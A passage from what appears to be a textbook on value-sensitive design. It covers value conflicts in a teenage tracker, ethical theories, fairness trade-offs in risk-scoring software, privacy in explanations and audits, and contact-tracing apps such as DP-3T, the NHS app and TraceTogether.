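Borning and Muller also objected to how researchers write about values. Many papers use "we" without making clear who is speaking, and they summarise participants' views in words that may carry the researchers' own values. Borning and Muller asked researchers to describe their backgrounds and to let participants speak for themselves. They also wanted researchers to say who drew up any list of values, in this case Western, upper-middle-class academics. Many researchers in the field now include a section on their own stance. Readers of a study on the tracker, for example, would want to know whether the researchers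 had teenage children. Disclosing this kind of information helps readers allow for bias, though the researchers still choose which quotations to print.

### Four answers to one family dispute

The obvious remedy is to add an ethical theory, as several projects have done. Mary Cummings used just war theory for a hypothetical weapons control system, and Aimee van Wynsberghe used the ethics of care for healthcare robots. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* uses the capability approach, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. The paper responds to the worry that designers follow stakeholders' values without asking whether people ought to hold them.

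Ethical theories would make the argument about the tracker more orderly. A utilitarian would compare the injuries that tracking might prevent with the anxiety and mistrust it might cause, and would want evidence about both. A Kantian would object to secret tracking even if it did some good, because it deceives the person it is supposed to protect, but would also recognise the parents' duty of care. Someone who used the capability approach might ask whether teenagers can learn to run their own lives if a parent is always watching. But someone has to choose the theory, and a company that hoped to sell trackers could try all three and adopt whichever most favoured selling them.

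As a compromise, Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren proposed in 2018 a set of mid-level principles that would be more definite than a list of values but less contentious than a complete theory. The four principles of medical ethics are the best-known example. In *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026) report doubts about whether these four are adequate for the technologies that families use to monitor elderly relatives.

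In the tracker dispute, parents can appeal to the principle of doing good, and teenagers to respect for autonomy. The principle of avoiding harm supports both, since a missing child may be in danger and a child under constant watch may suffer in other ways. Justice is a reason not to track daughters more closely than sons. The principles would rule out some designs, such as selling the location data to insurers, and they require each side to give reasons the other can recognise. But they have no assigned weights, and an app company usually lacks the precedents and ethics committees that help doctors apply them. The principles also tend to assume a competent adult patient, whereas this dispute is partly about how far a 14-year-old is competent to decide.

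Perhaps authority should come from a fair procedure instead. In discourse ethics, a rule is legitimate only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion. Fahri Yetim argued in 2011 that value-sensitive design needed this kind of discussion and a systematic way to identify who should take part. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* also proposes a procedural ethics, combined with ideas about capabilities. Discussion has a clear advantage over a survey because people have to listen to each other and may revise their views. Parents might learn that their teenagers would accept an alert if they failed to come home, and the teenagers might learn what their parents actually fear.

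However, families rarely discuss power freely. Moerenhout and colleagues imagine Helena, who is 81 and lives alone. After she falls, her children want a camera in her living room, a pillbox that records whether she takes her medicine, and a smartwatch that tracks her when she goes out. Helena refuses but does not tell them why. She is having a romance with a neighbour they would not approve of, and she sometimes skips a dose of her diabetes medicine. Her children become angry and tell her to accept the monitoring or move into residential care.

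If designers invited the whole family to a workshop, Helena would probably keep quiet about her best reasons for refusing. Similarly, a teenage boy who has not told his parents that he is gay cannot explain in front of them why he doesn't want them to see where he goes. The designers could interview him alone, but his parents may still pay for his phone and punish him for switching the app off. Moerenhout and colleagues want ethicists and designers to identify such tensions together before they look for solutions with stakeholders, which should make it easier to notice who cannot speak freely. They accept that some tensions will remain. Fair participation may therefore produce better information than any theory could, but it cannot give a design authority when the participants are so unequal.

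Human rights are meant to protect people even when a majority or their own family would overrule them. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy and gives those who can form their own views a right to express them on matters that affect them. It also recognises that parents should guide their children in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, which gives it a public authority that a design team's preferred moral theory lacks.

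Applied to the tracker, these rights would give parents a much stronger claim to know where an 11-year-old is than where a 17-year-old is. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to watch a teenager all day, who has to show that there is a good reason and that less monitoring would not be enough. This is more guidance than the other answers give, but the convention mainly binds governments, and it doesn't specify whether a parent may track a 15-year-old who comes home late from a concert. Moerenhout and colleagues also report a concern that a rights framework may leave out values such as those of care ethics, which is about relationships. For example, a tracker could damage the trust between a mother and her son without violating anyone's rights.

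Rights therefore seem the best place to start, mainly because they protect the weaker party without requiring that party to win the discussion. The designers would still need private interviews to learn what tracking does to people, and moral argument to deal with cases that rights leave open. Manders-Huits was right that the method needs more than stakeholders' opinions, but it is less clear that it needs a single theory.

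### What students found with three theories

In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2022) tested what happens when people use ethical theories to look for values. The participants were 71 master's students of information systems, most of them in their twenties. In one semester, 24 students analysed an imaginary smart teddy bear and 12 an imaginary app for bicycle couriers, all working alone. In the next, 35 students, mostly in pairs, analysed a real telemedicine platform that a local start-up was developing.

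The students had about six hours of teaching on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, the three theories that teams also use under the IEEE 7000 standard. They then applied the theories in that order and named the value behind each effect they thought of. They produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. Two coders sorted these into 113 kinds and distinguished intrinsic values, such as health, which are good in themselves, from instrumental values, such as ease of use, which are good as a means to something else.

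| Theory | What the students considered | Value ideas | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Consequences of widespread use for direct and indirect stakeholders | 583 | Instrumental values 47.3%, intrinsic values 46.7% |
| Virtue ethics | Effects of widespread use on people's character | 386 | Virtues 66.3%, intrinsic values 21.0% |
| Duty ethics | Personal principles, fit to be universal laws, that the product would support or harm | 295 | Intrinsic values 56.9% |

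Students using virtue ethics raised possibilities that a privacy checklist would miss, such as that a child who always has a digital companion might become less brave, or that couriers who seldom deal with other people might lose a healthy ambition. Duty ethics drew attention to freedom and equality but also led many to repeat what they had already said. For every product, more than half of the students named privacy at this stage. Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that some of the most popular values came from public debate rather than ethical reflection.

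About half of the students' ideas concerned the well-being of individuals, and only 10.5% were about society. Hardly any were about the natural environment, apart from the thought that bicycle deliveries might make a city greener. Even with all three theories, students did not think about the waste from a discarded electronic toy. This counts against the hope that adding a theory will correct a designer's blind spots, although Bednar and Spiekermann tested only simplified versions of three Western theories on students at one stage of their careers.

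Some results follow almost automatically from the questions, since people asked about character will mostly talk about virtues. Everyone applied the theories in the same order, so students might have run out of ideas by the time they reached duty ethics. Two pilot studies make this less likely, because duty ethics still produced the fewest ideas when it came before virtue ethics and when different people used each theory. The 71 students produced only about 54 separate analyses because some worked in pairs. The coders' agreement on the first semester's ideas was good but not perfect, at 0.69 for the bear and 0.65 for the courier app on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

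Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that the theories uncover far more than the lists of principles that companies and governments publish. They compared the students' ideas with 11 themes that recur in 84 documents on AI ethics. The ideas covered all 11 for each product, except transparency for the bear and sustainability for telemedicine. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the coders counted freedom, autonomy, control and independence separately, while the list has one theme for all of them. No group of students worked from a list, and none interviewed parents, couriers or patients. In a companion study, Bednar and Spiekermann compared the same students' ideas with conventional product plans, but the students had all drawn up those plans first, so they knew the product better when they turned to ethics.

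The coders recorded when a student mentioned kindness and whether the student thought the product would help or harm it. They did not judge whether a talking bear makes children kinder, or whether kindness matters more than the child's privacy. Producing 583 ideas makes utilitarianism a good aid to brainstorming, but the number is not evidence that the theory is true, or that a designer should follow it when parents and children disagree.

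### What evidence could settle

Researchers could settle more of this dispute than they have. They could randomly assign design teams to start from the standard list, local interviews or ethical theories, have them all design the same product, and compare the harms each team predicted with users' complaints after release. If teams using the list kept missing problems that the interviewing teams found, Le Dantec and his co-authors would have a much stronger case.

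The tracker raises factual questions too. Researchers could find out whether tracking gets help to teenagers faster in an emergency, whether tracked teenagers hide more from their parents, and whether they say different things when their parents are out of the room. Researchers could ask the same people at 25 whether they were glad of it. They could also give several independent panels the same evidence. If the panels reached very different decisions, a company could claim little authority for the one it happened to consult. Agreement would be more reassuring, but the panels might only share a prejudice.

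Suppose the studies found that tracking prevents one serious injury a year among 10,000 teenagers and makes 2,000 of them feel that their parents don't trust them. A father and his daughter could both accept these figures and still disagree about how much distrust is acceptable to prevent one injury, and about whether her refusal to be tracked should be final. Experiments can't settle these questions, but the company has to answer them in part when it decides what the app will let a father do without his daughter's consent.

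## What designers can do when values conflict

Designers can face a conflict even when everyone cares about the same values. Van de Poel gives the example of a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy, but reducing its weight makes it harder to fit airbags and other safety equipment. With the teenage tracker, the conflict was between people. Stakeholders may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means, or what it requires of a particular design.

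Values conflict only if different designs are best for different values and no value always comes first. A hospital that put confidentiality above any gain in convenience would have no conflict, because it would choose the most confidential records system and consider convenience only to break a tie.

### Four strategies

When values conflict, designers can use four strategies from Design for Values. They can calculate a trade-off, set thresholds, respecify the values, or innovate. Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel included these strategies in a course for Dutch government IT staff (*Digital ethics by design*, 2025). Slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, label them "Only the best", "Good enough", "Think again" and "Try harder", respectively.

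Designers can calculate a trade-off by scoring each option on each value and deciding how much of one value makes up for a loss of another. Suppose a carmaker can fit an ordinary seat belt, a belt with a warning sound, or a system that stops the car from starting until everyone has buckled up. The last is the safest, and the first leaves people the most freedom. In a cost-benefit analysis, the carmaker would express both values in money. It could estimate how many lives each option saves, but it would struggle to find a credible price for freedom. Asking people to put a price on it doesn't settle the matter, because their answers depend on how the question is put. For example, people typically demand much more money to give up a piece of unspoilt nature than they would pay to keep it.

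Designers who rank the options instead of using prices can still fail to find a best one. Suppose a hospital compares three records systems, A, B and C. For confidentiality the order from best to worst is A, B, C; for speed it is B, C, A; and for accountability it is C, A, B. A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting values doesn't identify a best system. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when there are at least three options, every rule for combining rankings into an overall ranking breaks at least one modest condition. These conditions include that no single voter always gets their way and that the order of two options doesn't depend on a third. Maarten Franssen, a philosopher at Delft, argued in 2005 that the theorem applies to engineers' criteria as well as to voters.

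Designers can avoid Arrow's result if they know how much better one option is than another, on scales that are comparable across values. But some values may be incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit of measurement, and even looking for one may be wrong. Someone who would betray a friend for a large enough sum has arguably misunderstood friendship, and a hospital can't excuse leaking a patient's psychiatric notes by pointing to the total time its doctors saved.

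Designers can set a minimum threshold for each value and accept any option that meets every threshold, which avoids the need to measure the values in a common unit. After governments banned the coolant in household refrigerators for damaging the ozone layer, manufacturers needed a replacement. Adding hydrogen to the molecule made a coolant break down sooner in the atmosphere but also made it more flammable. Two engineers, Mark McLinden and David Didion, in effect set limits for toxicity, flammability and atmospheric lifetime, and only one of the leading candidates, HFC-134a, met all three.

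The weakness of thresholds is that the result depends on where designers set them. A coolant that was far better for the climate but slightly too flammable would have failed. Several options may also pass, or none. Thresholds are easiest to defend when they come from law or a clear moral obligation, since a company that chooses its own can set them so that its existing product passes.

Environmental groups objected to the use of HFC-134a as a coolant because it warms the climate over a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Greenpeace persuaded a refrigerator maker in the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant instead, and a German safety institute approved the product. Other European manufacturers were able to follow because engineers had redefined safety from using a coolant that doesn't burn to keeping the risk of explosion from the whole refrigerator low.

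This was a good respecification, because households care whether a refrigerator explodes and have little reason to care about its chemistry. Other respecifications remove the conflict only by weakening the value. It seems too convenient, for example, to define real freedom as making responsible choices, so that a car that won't start until the seat belt is fastened leaves a driver who supports the seat-belt law perfectly free. A company could similarly define privacy as whatever its users accepted in the terms of service. A reasonable check is to ask the people who cared most about the original value whether they recognise the new version.

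Innovation can ease a value conflict by adding a new option. In 1972, when the Dutch government planned to close off the Oosterschelde estuary completely, students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a storm barrier that would normally stay open. The privacy-preserving road toll similarly eased the conflict between privacy and revenue. But designers can't predict when they will find such an option, and it may be expensive or cause new problems. Even a successful one often leaves a smaller conflict behind.

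The strategies work better together than alone. Designers can first set thresholds based on moral obligations, to rule out plainly unacceptable options, and then look for new designs that do better on every value. Trading off one value against another is then less troubling, because every remaining option meets the obligations. If no option meets them, designers can reconsider how they specified the values, but they should also consider not building the product.

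### Value dams and value flows

When the conflict is between people, designers can ask them which features they could not tolerate. Jessica Miller and her colleagues developed a method for this in 2007 while working on a code-sharing system at a large software company. They called a feature a value dam if even a few stakeholders strongly oppose it, and a value flow if many stakeholders want it because of their values. The design team removes the dams first and then builds in as many of the flows as it can.

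Employees at the company objected to a system that logged their searches, because the searches might reveal what they didn't know. Many also wanted to see how often colleagues used the code they had contributed. The team therefore recorded how often people used each piece of code and let them rate it, but did not record who had searched for what. The system could protect privacy and still support awareness of colleagues' work because counting how often code was used did not require logging each person's searches.

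Researchers used the same idea when they showed patients ways of protecting their heart implants from hackers. Eleven patients gave usable opinions on eight systems. Six disliked a visible tattoo of the password, and one Jewish patient said a tattoo on the arm meant a concentration camp. Designers who follow a majority vote could easily overlook an objection like this, which is a good reason to let a small group block a feature that everyone would have to use. Nobody disliked a device that medical staff would hold against the patient's body to gain access, but only three patients liked it. Five liked a wristband that also called for help in an emergency, and three disliked it.

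No single system suited everyone, so the researchers put together a set of three: the device for medical staff, the emergency wristband, and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. Nine of the eleven patients liked at least one of these. Strict use of the method would have excluded the wristband and the tattoo, since three patients disliked each. Offering a choice allowed both to stay, although hospitals would then need equipment for all three systems.

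The method relies on what people say they oppose, so the problem Manders-Huits raised about surveys applies here too. A few landlords might strongly oppose a feature that lets tenants report unsafe housing, and their objection would count as a dam unless the designers had some moral reason to discount it. Designers must also decide how many objections are enough to count as a dam. Van de Poel points out that negotiating a compromise instead may produce a result that suits the most powerful stakeholders and neglects marginalised people or future generations.

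### When no option is better

*Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* (Felber, Lipworth and colleagues, 2025) draws on 60 interviews with older people and carers in Switzerland. A professional carer wanted machines to take over routine measurements such as blood pressure, to free up time for other things, but an older person living at home said such visits were among the few human contacts left to people in care. Values can also conflict within one person. A woman whose grandmother might fall on a walk in the forest thought a tracking device would be a relief, but also surveillance.

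Drawing on Friedman and Hendry, Felber and colleagues suggest looking for an action that both sides can support for different reasons. A care home could automate the measurements and commit its staff to spending the saved time on exercise with residents. This would be a good solution if the home kept its promise, but a manager could employ fewer people instead. Designers could also make the system easy to change in case people's values shift, though this is little help to anyone who needs care now.

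Sometimes the reasons for each option don't determine which is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes two options as "on a par" when neither is better but they are not equal. If they were equal, a tiny improvement to one would make it the better choice, but often it doesn't. For example, a social media feed could show people opinions they disagree with, which serves diversity of opinion, or posts they like, which arguably serves their autonomy. Making one version load slightly faster would not make it the better choice.

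Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, people can create a reason to choose one by committing to it, as someone creates a reason by making a promise. A company might commit to diversity of opinion and choose its feed accordingly. Such a commitment can't justify an option that ordinary reasons have already ruled out, such as a feed that endangers children. It also raises the question of who should commit. The company could decide for everyone, let each user choose, or leave the matter to public authorities if the feed affects society at large. Felber and colleagues would give older people priority in decisions about care technology, since it is mainly meant for them. This is reasonable, but a company has an incentive to declare two options on a par before it has looked hard for a reason to reject the more profitable one.

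### Three kinds of bias

Fairness might seem easier, because engineers can measure and reduce errors. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguished three kinds of bias by origin, and *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) applies these to machine learning.

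| Kind of bias | Where it comes from | Example in a tax office's software |
|---|---|---|
| Preexisting | Prejudice in society or in the people who shape the system | The software learns from the decisions of officials who distrusted immigrants |
| Technical | Limits of the technology, or attempts to put human matters into numbers | The form has no field for irregular income, so street traders' honest returns look suspicious |
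| Emergent | Changes in users or society after the design is finished | The software expects one employer per person, and many people start doing several small jobs |

Simon and colleagues report a concern that research on fair machine learning concentrates on preexisting bias and neglects the other two kinds. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The street traders, for example, need another field on the form, and better training data would not help them.

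### A conflict that innovation cannot remove

Even a tax office that dealt with all three kinds of bias would have to decide what fairness means. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions in a few years. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, software that American judges and parole officers use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS made the more damaging mistake, overestimating risk, more often for Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, it had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the software was fair because its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

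Both sides could be right about the figures. To see why, suppose the tax office uses software to flag returns for inspection, and compare two groups of 1,000 taxpayers. The base rate, the share of returns that contain a serious error, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Three measures describe how well the software works:

- Precision is the share of flagged returns that really contain an error.
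- Recall is the share of faulty returns that the software flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct returns that the software flags by mistake.

The office wants to treat the groups alike, and its software has a precision of 80% and a recall of 80% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty returns | 500 | 200 |
| Correct returns | 500 | 800 |
| Faulty returns flagged, at 80% recall | 400 | 160 |
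| All returns flagged, at 80% precision | 500 | 200 |
| Correct returns flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 out of 500, or 20% | 40 out of 800, or 5% |

An honest taxpayer in group A is therefore four times as likely to face an inspection as an honest taxpayer in group B. The programmers did not make a mistake. Once they fix the base rate, precision and recall, arithmetic determines the false positive rate:

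false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

If precision and recall are the same in both groups, only the last part of the formula differs. It is 1 for group A (0.5 ÷ 0.5) and 0.25 for group B (0.2 ÷ 0.8), which gives the ratio of four to one. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result at about the same time.

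Better software would reduce the false positive rates but would not make them equal between the groups. If the office raised precision and recall to 95% in both groups, the rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. Far fewer honest people would face an inspection, but the ratio would still be four to one. The difference would disappear only if the base rates became equal, the software never flagged a correct return, or it never found a faulty one, which would defeat its purpose.

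The office could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up equality on another measure. If it kept recall at 80% and let group B's false positive rate rise to 20%, the software would flag 160 correct returns in group B along with the 160 faulty ones, and precision for that group would drop to 50%. This would equalize the false positive rates by treating group B worse, without helping anyone in group A. Alternatively, the office could flag fewer returns in group A until its false positive rate fell to 5%, but with the same software it would miss more of that group's faulty returns.

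### What the arithmetic leaves to judgement

The formula doesn't determine which measure should be equal. That depends partly on what a false alarm does to people. If an inspection means a polite letter asking for a receipt, the office might reasonably care most about equal precision, so that a flag is equally reliable for everyone. If an inspection freezes a family's benefits for months, the false positive rate seems more important, because false alarms harm honest people. The case for equalizing that rate is stronger still when a wrong prediction might keep a defendant in prison.

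The office should also find out why the base rates differ. Group A may contain more self-employed people, who fill in harder forms. If so, simpler forms would reduce both the errors and the gap between the groups. The figures may also be wrong. If inspectors have always looked harder at group A, they will have found more errors there, and the recorded base rate will partly reflect that extra scrutiny. COMPAS has a similar problem, because its developers and critics could count new arrests but not new crimes, and the police don't watch every neighbourhood equally.

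The four strategies can still limit the damage. The office could set a threshold, such as a false positive rate of no more than 10% in any group, and accept that it will catch fewer faulty returns. It could also change what happens after a flag, for example by having an official read the return before anyone contacts the taxpayer. Honest people in group A would still attract more suspicion but suffer less from it. The office ought to publish its choice and its reasons, because taxpayers can't challenge a definition of fairness they don't know about.

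### Checking for discrimination without a register of ethnicity

To calculate these figures for ethnic groups, the office would need the data on ethnicity that it removed to prevent bias. To estimate recall and false positive rates, it would also have to inspect some returns at random, including those of people it has no reason to suspect, because it learns whether a return was correct only if somebody inspects it.

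The amended AI Act permits audits with sensitive data under strict conditions, and British law has a broader exception for monitoring equality. An organisation may process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to check whether it treats people equally, but not to make decisions about a particular person. Anyone can tell the organisation in writing to stop using their data. The office would still have to ask people for the data, and those with most reason to fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. Their caution is understandable, since Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War and the German occupiers used them to find Jews.

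Some organisations estimate ethnicity instead of asking people about it. American regulators have used surnames and neighbourhoods to calculate the probability that a borrower belongs to a particular group. Errors in these estimates can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is. The method also creates sensitive data about people who never agreed to provide any.

In 2020, Airbnb began a project that keeps data on guests' perceived race separate from their accounts. An outside partner looks at guests' first names and profile photographs, without other account details, and records what race a viewer would probably perceive. Airbnb found that in 2021 guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book in the United States, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Perceived race is the right thing to measure when hosts react to a photograph, but it would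 be much less useful to a tax office, whose software doesn't use photographs.

Cryptography makes it possible to count the people in a group without seeing who belongs to it. Suppose two independent organisations help the tax office with its audit. A taxpayer who belongs to group A has the secret value 1, and everyone else has the value 0. Each taxpayer's computer splits this value into two random-looking numbers, such as 58 and −57, and sends one to each organisation. Neither organisation can work out the value from its number alone. To count the honest people in group A who faced an inspection, each organisation adds up its numbers for all the honest people the software flagged. Adding the two totals together gives the answer. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues showed in 2018 that related techniques could also train a model to meet a fairness requirement while keeping everyone's sensitive data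 encrypted.

This protects people better than a register would, but it has drawbacks. The organisations must not share their numbers with each other, and somebody has to pay them. The auditors have to suppress small counts, because a count that includes only one member of a group reveals that person's ethnicity. They may then miss discrimination against the smallest minorities. They also can't examine individual cases to find out why the software went wrong. These drawbacks are acceptable for a routine check, but an investigation into serious harm may require a few trusted people to see the actual records.

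### Explanations that reveal too much

Transparency can conflict with privacy when an organisation's explanation of its software discloses something personal. The slides from KNVI describe NarxCare, an American tool that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. A patient named Kathryn could not get these painkillers because of a high score, probably due to medicine for her pets. An explanation would have let her point out the mistake. But if software has learned from other people's records, explaining its results may reveal facts about those people.

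The danger is most obvious when software explains a decision by example. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that someone of the same age, in the same postcode, got the loan with an income of €42,000 and no debts. If the system copied this example from a real customer, the applicant may recognise a neighbour and learn the neighbour's income. Sofie Goethals and colleagues described this kind of attack in 2023 and proposed that each example fit at least a certain number of people, say ten, by giving ranges instead of exact values. The bank would then say "an income between €40,000 and €45,000". The neighbour is safer, but the advice is less exact and may be wrong for some people within the range.

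Other explanations leak personal data less directly. Many list how strongly each piece of information affected the result. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed in 2021 that some explanations of this type help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A model often behaves differently on records it was trained on, and the explanation can make that difference easier to detect. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with an opioid addiction, an attacker who learns that a man's record was in the training data also learns his diagnosis.

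Engineers can limit what a model learns about any one person by adding carefully measured noise during training, a form of differential privacy. This usually makes the model less accurate, and small groups often lose the most accuracy. Engineers can also limit how many explanations one person may request, which hinders attackers but also journalists and researchers looking for bias. Or they can use a simple model with a few well-understood rules. The rules serve as the explanation and need not contain anybody's record, but the model will make more mistakes on some tasks.

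In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but supplying a complex formula would not. If a company believes that a full explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

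This is better than letting the company decide, though few people will go to court over a contract for €10 a month. Designers can prevent many such disputes by separating what the affected person needs from what an auditor needs. To correct her score, Kathryn only had to know which prescriptions the software had counted, and those were all in her own name. An auditor checking whether the tool makes the same mistake about other pet owners needs many patients' records, but can work under a duty of confidentiality.

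## Privacy against collective benefit in two national systems

Some information systems benefit the public only if most people take part. In 2020, health authorities were tracing people who had been near someone infected with Covid-19, and the United States was conducting its census. Both tasks could expose individuals. A list of someone's contacts might reveal an affair or a journalist's source, and a census table might reveal that more people live in a flat than the lease allows. In both cases, engineers tried to protect individuals while keeping the public benefit.

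### Matching contacts on the phone

Contact tracers traditionally ask infected people whom they have met, and then telephone those contacts. But infected people can't name strangers they were near on a train. Phones can help, because nearby phones can pick up each other's Bluetooth signals. Designers disagreed about whether to match contacts on people's own phones or on a central server.

The best-known design for matching on phones is DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing). *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020) describes how members of a European initiative called PEPP-PT formed the DP-3T group to offer a decentralised alternative. The group's white paper, *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020), presents three versions. The simplest works like this when two strangers, Ana and Ben, sit next to each other on a train:

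1. Each day, Ana's phone makes a new secret key by putting the previous day's key through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.
2. From that key, the phone derives a series of random-looking identifiers. It broadcasts one at a time and changes it often, so that nobody can follow Ana by her phone's signal.
3. Ben's phone stores the identifiers it picks up, along with the signal strength, the length of the encounter and a rough time.
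4. Ana tests positive. A health official authorises her to upload her key from the first day on which she could have infected anyone. Her phone then starts again with a fresh key.
5. Ben's phone downloads the keys of all infected users, recalculates their identifiers and compares them with the ones it has stored. It finds a match, estimates the risk and warns Ben.

Ana needs to upload only one key, because Ben's phone can calculate the following days' keys from it. The hash function prevents anyone from working backwards to her keys from before she was infectious. The server holds Ana's key but has no record of whom she met.

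*Dependability Engineering in Isabelle* (2021) explains that Apple and Google built the core of this design into their phones in May 2020. Their interface publishes a separate key for each day, which makes it harder to connect one day's identifiers with the next day's. Britain's health service had first built a centralised app, but in tests it detected only 4% of nearby iPhones, compared with 75% of Android phones, because Apple restricts what ordinary apps can do with Bluetooth in the background. In June, Britain switched to the Apple and Google interface, which solved this problem. The two companies had therefore largely determined which design Britain used, regardless of British officials' views on privacy.

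### Matching contacts on a server

According to *SpreadMeNot* (2020), the health authority in PEPP-PT's centralised designs generates the identifiers and sends them to people's phones. When Ana tests positive, her phone uploads the identifiers it has collected from other phones, including Ben's. The authority's server can link each identifier to a user, so it calculates Ben's risk and warns him.

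This shows epidemiologists who met whom. They can see how many contacts an infected person had, look for clusters, and adjust the definition of a risky encounter by checking which contacts later fell ill. If users have registered a phone number, a contact tracer can also call Ben to make sure he understood the warning and has somebody to bring him food. A health authority that uses DP-3T loses most of this, but it has much less sensitive data to guard and perhaps more users, if people trust the system more.

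The map is dangerous because anyone who gets hold of the authority's keys could track every registered user. That might be a hacker, a dishonest employee or a later government.

But DP-3T also has a privacy problem. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) criticises it for protecting people like Ben better than people like Ana, because her phone has to publish enough information for strangers' phones to recognise her. If Ben modifies his app to record exactly when it picked up each identifier, he may be able to work out that the infected person was the woman on the train. A shop could identify infected customers in the same way with a Bluetooth receiver and a camera. The cryptographer Serge Vaudenay argued on such grounds that decentralisation creates new threats to privacy. Another version of DP-3T makes a patient's identifiers harder to link to one another, but it requires everyone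 to download more data.

A centralised app does not fully protect Ana either, because Ben can guess who was infected if he met only one person that week. The main difference is that DP-3T protects her better from a government, while a centralised system protects her better from curious neighbours. DP-3T's priority seems right because a government can misuse data about millions of people at once. Someone who fears an abusive ex-partner more than the police might reasonably disagree.

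### How many infections the NHS app prevented

The NHS Covid-19 app, which used the Apple and Google interface, started in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Chris Wymant and colleagues published the first large evaluation of it in *Nature* in 2021. The app sent about 1.7 million warnings from its launch to the end of December 2020, and they estimated its effect over that period in two ways.

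The researchers estimated the number of cases averted in two ways. The first used a model. About 6% of the people who received a warning later tested positive, so the app reached roughly 100,000 infected people. The researchers made assumptions about how well these people isolated, then calculated how many people they would otherwise have infected, directly or through others. This gave 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. The second method compared neighbouring local authorities that were similar in other ways but had different shares of people using the app, and gave 594,000 cases averted, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. Each additional percentage point of users reduced cases by 0.8% according to the model and 2.3% according to the comparison.

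The comparison may overstate the app's effect, because people in places where many installed it may also have been more careful in ways the matching did not account for. The model depends on how people behaved after a warning, which the researchers could not observe directly.

*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* extends the estimates to the app's first full year.

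| Averted from September 2020 to September 2021 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1 million | 450,000 to 1.4 million |
| Hospital cases | 44,000 | 20,000 to 60,000 |
| Deaths | 9,600 | 4,600 to 13,000 |

The ranges reflect different assumptions about how much people reduced risky contact after a warning. The researchers also had to estimate delays and how many people would have learned of their infection in some other way. Privacy accounts for part of this uncertainty, because nobody could track whether people who received warnings stayed at home. Even the lowest estimate is a large benefit from a system that never gave the government a list of contacts. The estimates do not show that a centralised app would have done worse, since no country ran both kinds on similar populations.

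Anonymity had other drawbacks. People on low incomes whom contact tracers told to isolate could claim £500, but those warned by the app were at first ineligible because officials could not identify them. The government found a way to pay them in December 2020. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update that would have let infected users upload a list of places they had checked in to, because the companies' rules banned apps from collecting location data through the interface.

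*Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* reports that users also complained of false alarms that cost them income. In one week of July 2021 the app sent nearly 700,000 warnings, and employers ran short of staff. The government responded by having the app look back two days instead of five for contacts of infected people who had no symptoms. The cryptography worked equally well with either period. Ministers had to decide how many extra infections they would accept to keep more people at work.

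### Singapore's assurance

Singapore introduced the TraceTogether app in March 2020. People registered with a phone number, and the health ministry's server sent their phones encrypted identifiers that only the ministry could decode. Phones stored one another's identifiers and deleted them after about three weeks. Users who tested positive uploaded their logs, and contact tracers decoded them and called the people listed.

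Ministers assured the public that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had the app or a small wearable token that did the same job. That month a home affairs minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, admitted that he had not thought of this law when he gave the assurance. The police had already used this power in a murder investigation.

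In February Parliament allowed police to access the data only for investigating seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. This limit was stricter than the general law but weaker than the original assurance. How much the episode damaged trust is hard to judge, because the government later required the app or token for entry to places such as shopping centres.

| Protection | TraceTogether | DP-3T and the Apple and Google interface |
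|---|---|---|
| Strangers cannot follow a phone by its signals | Technical: identifiers change and only the ministry can decode them | Technical: identifiers change |
| The phone forgets old contacts | Technical: automatic deletion | Technical: automatic deletion |
| The authority cannot name an infected person's contacts | None, because staff had to telephone them | Technical: the server never receives the contacts |
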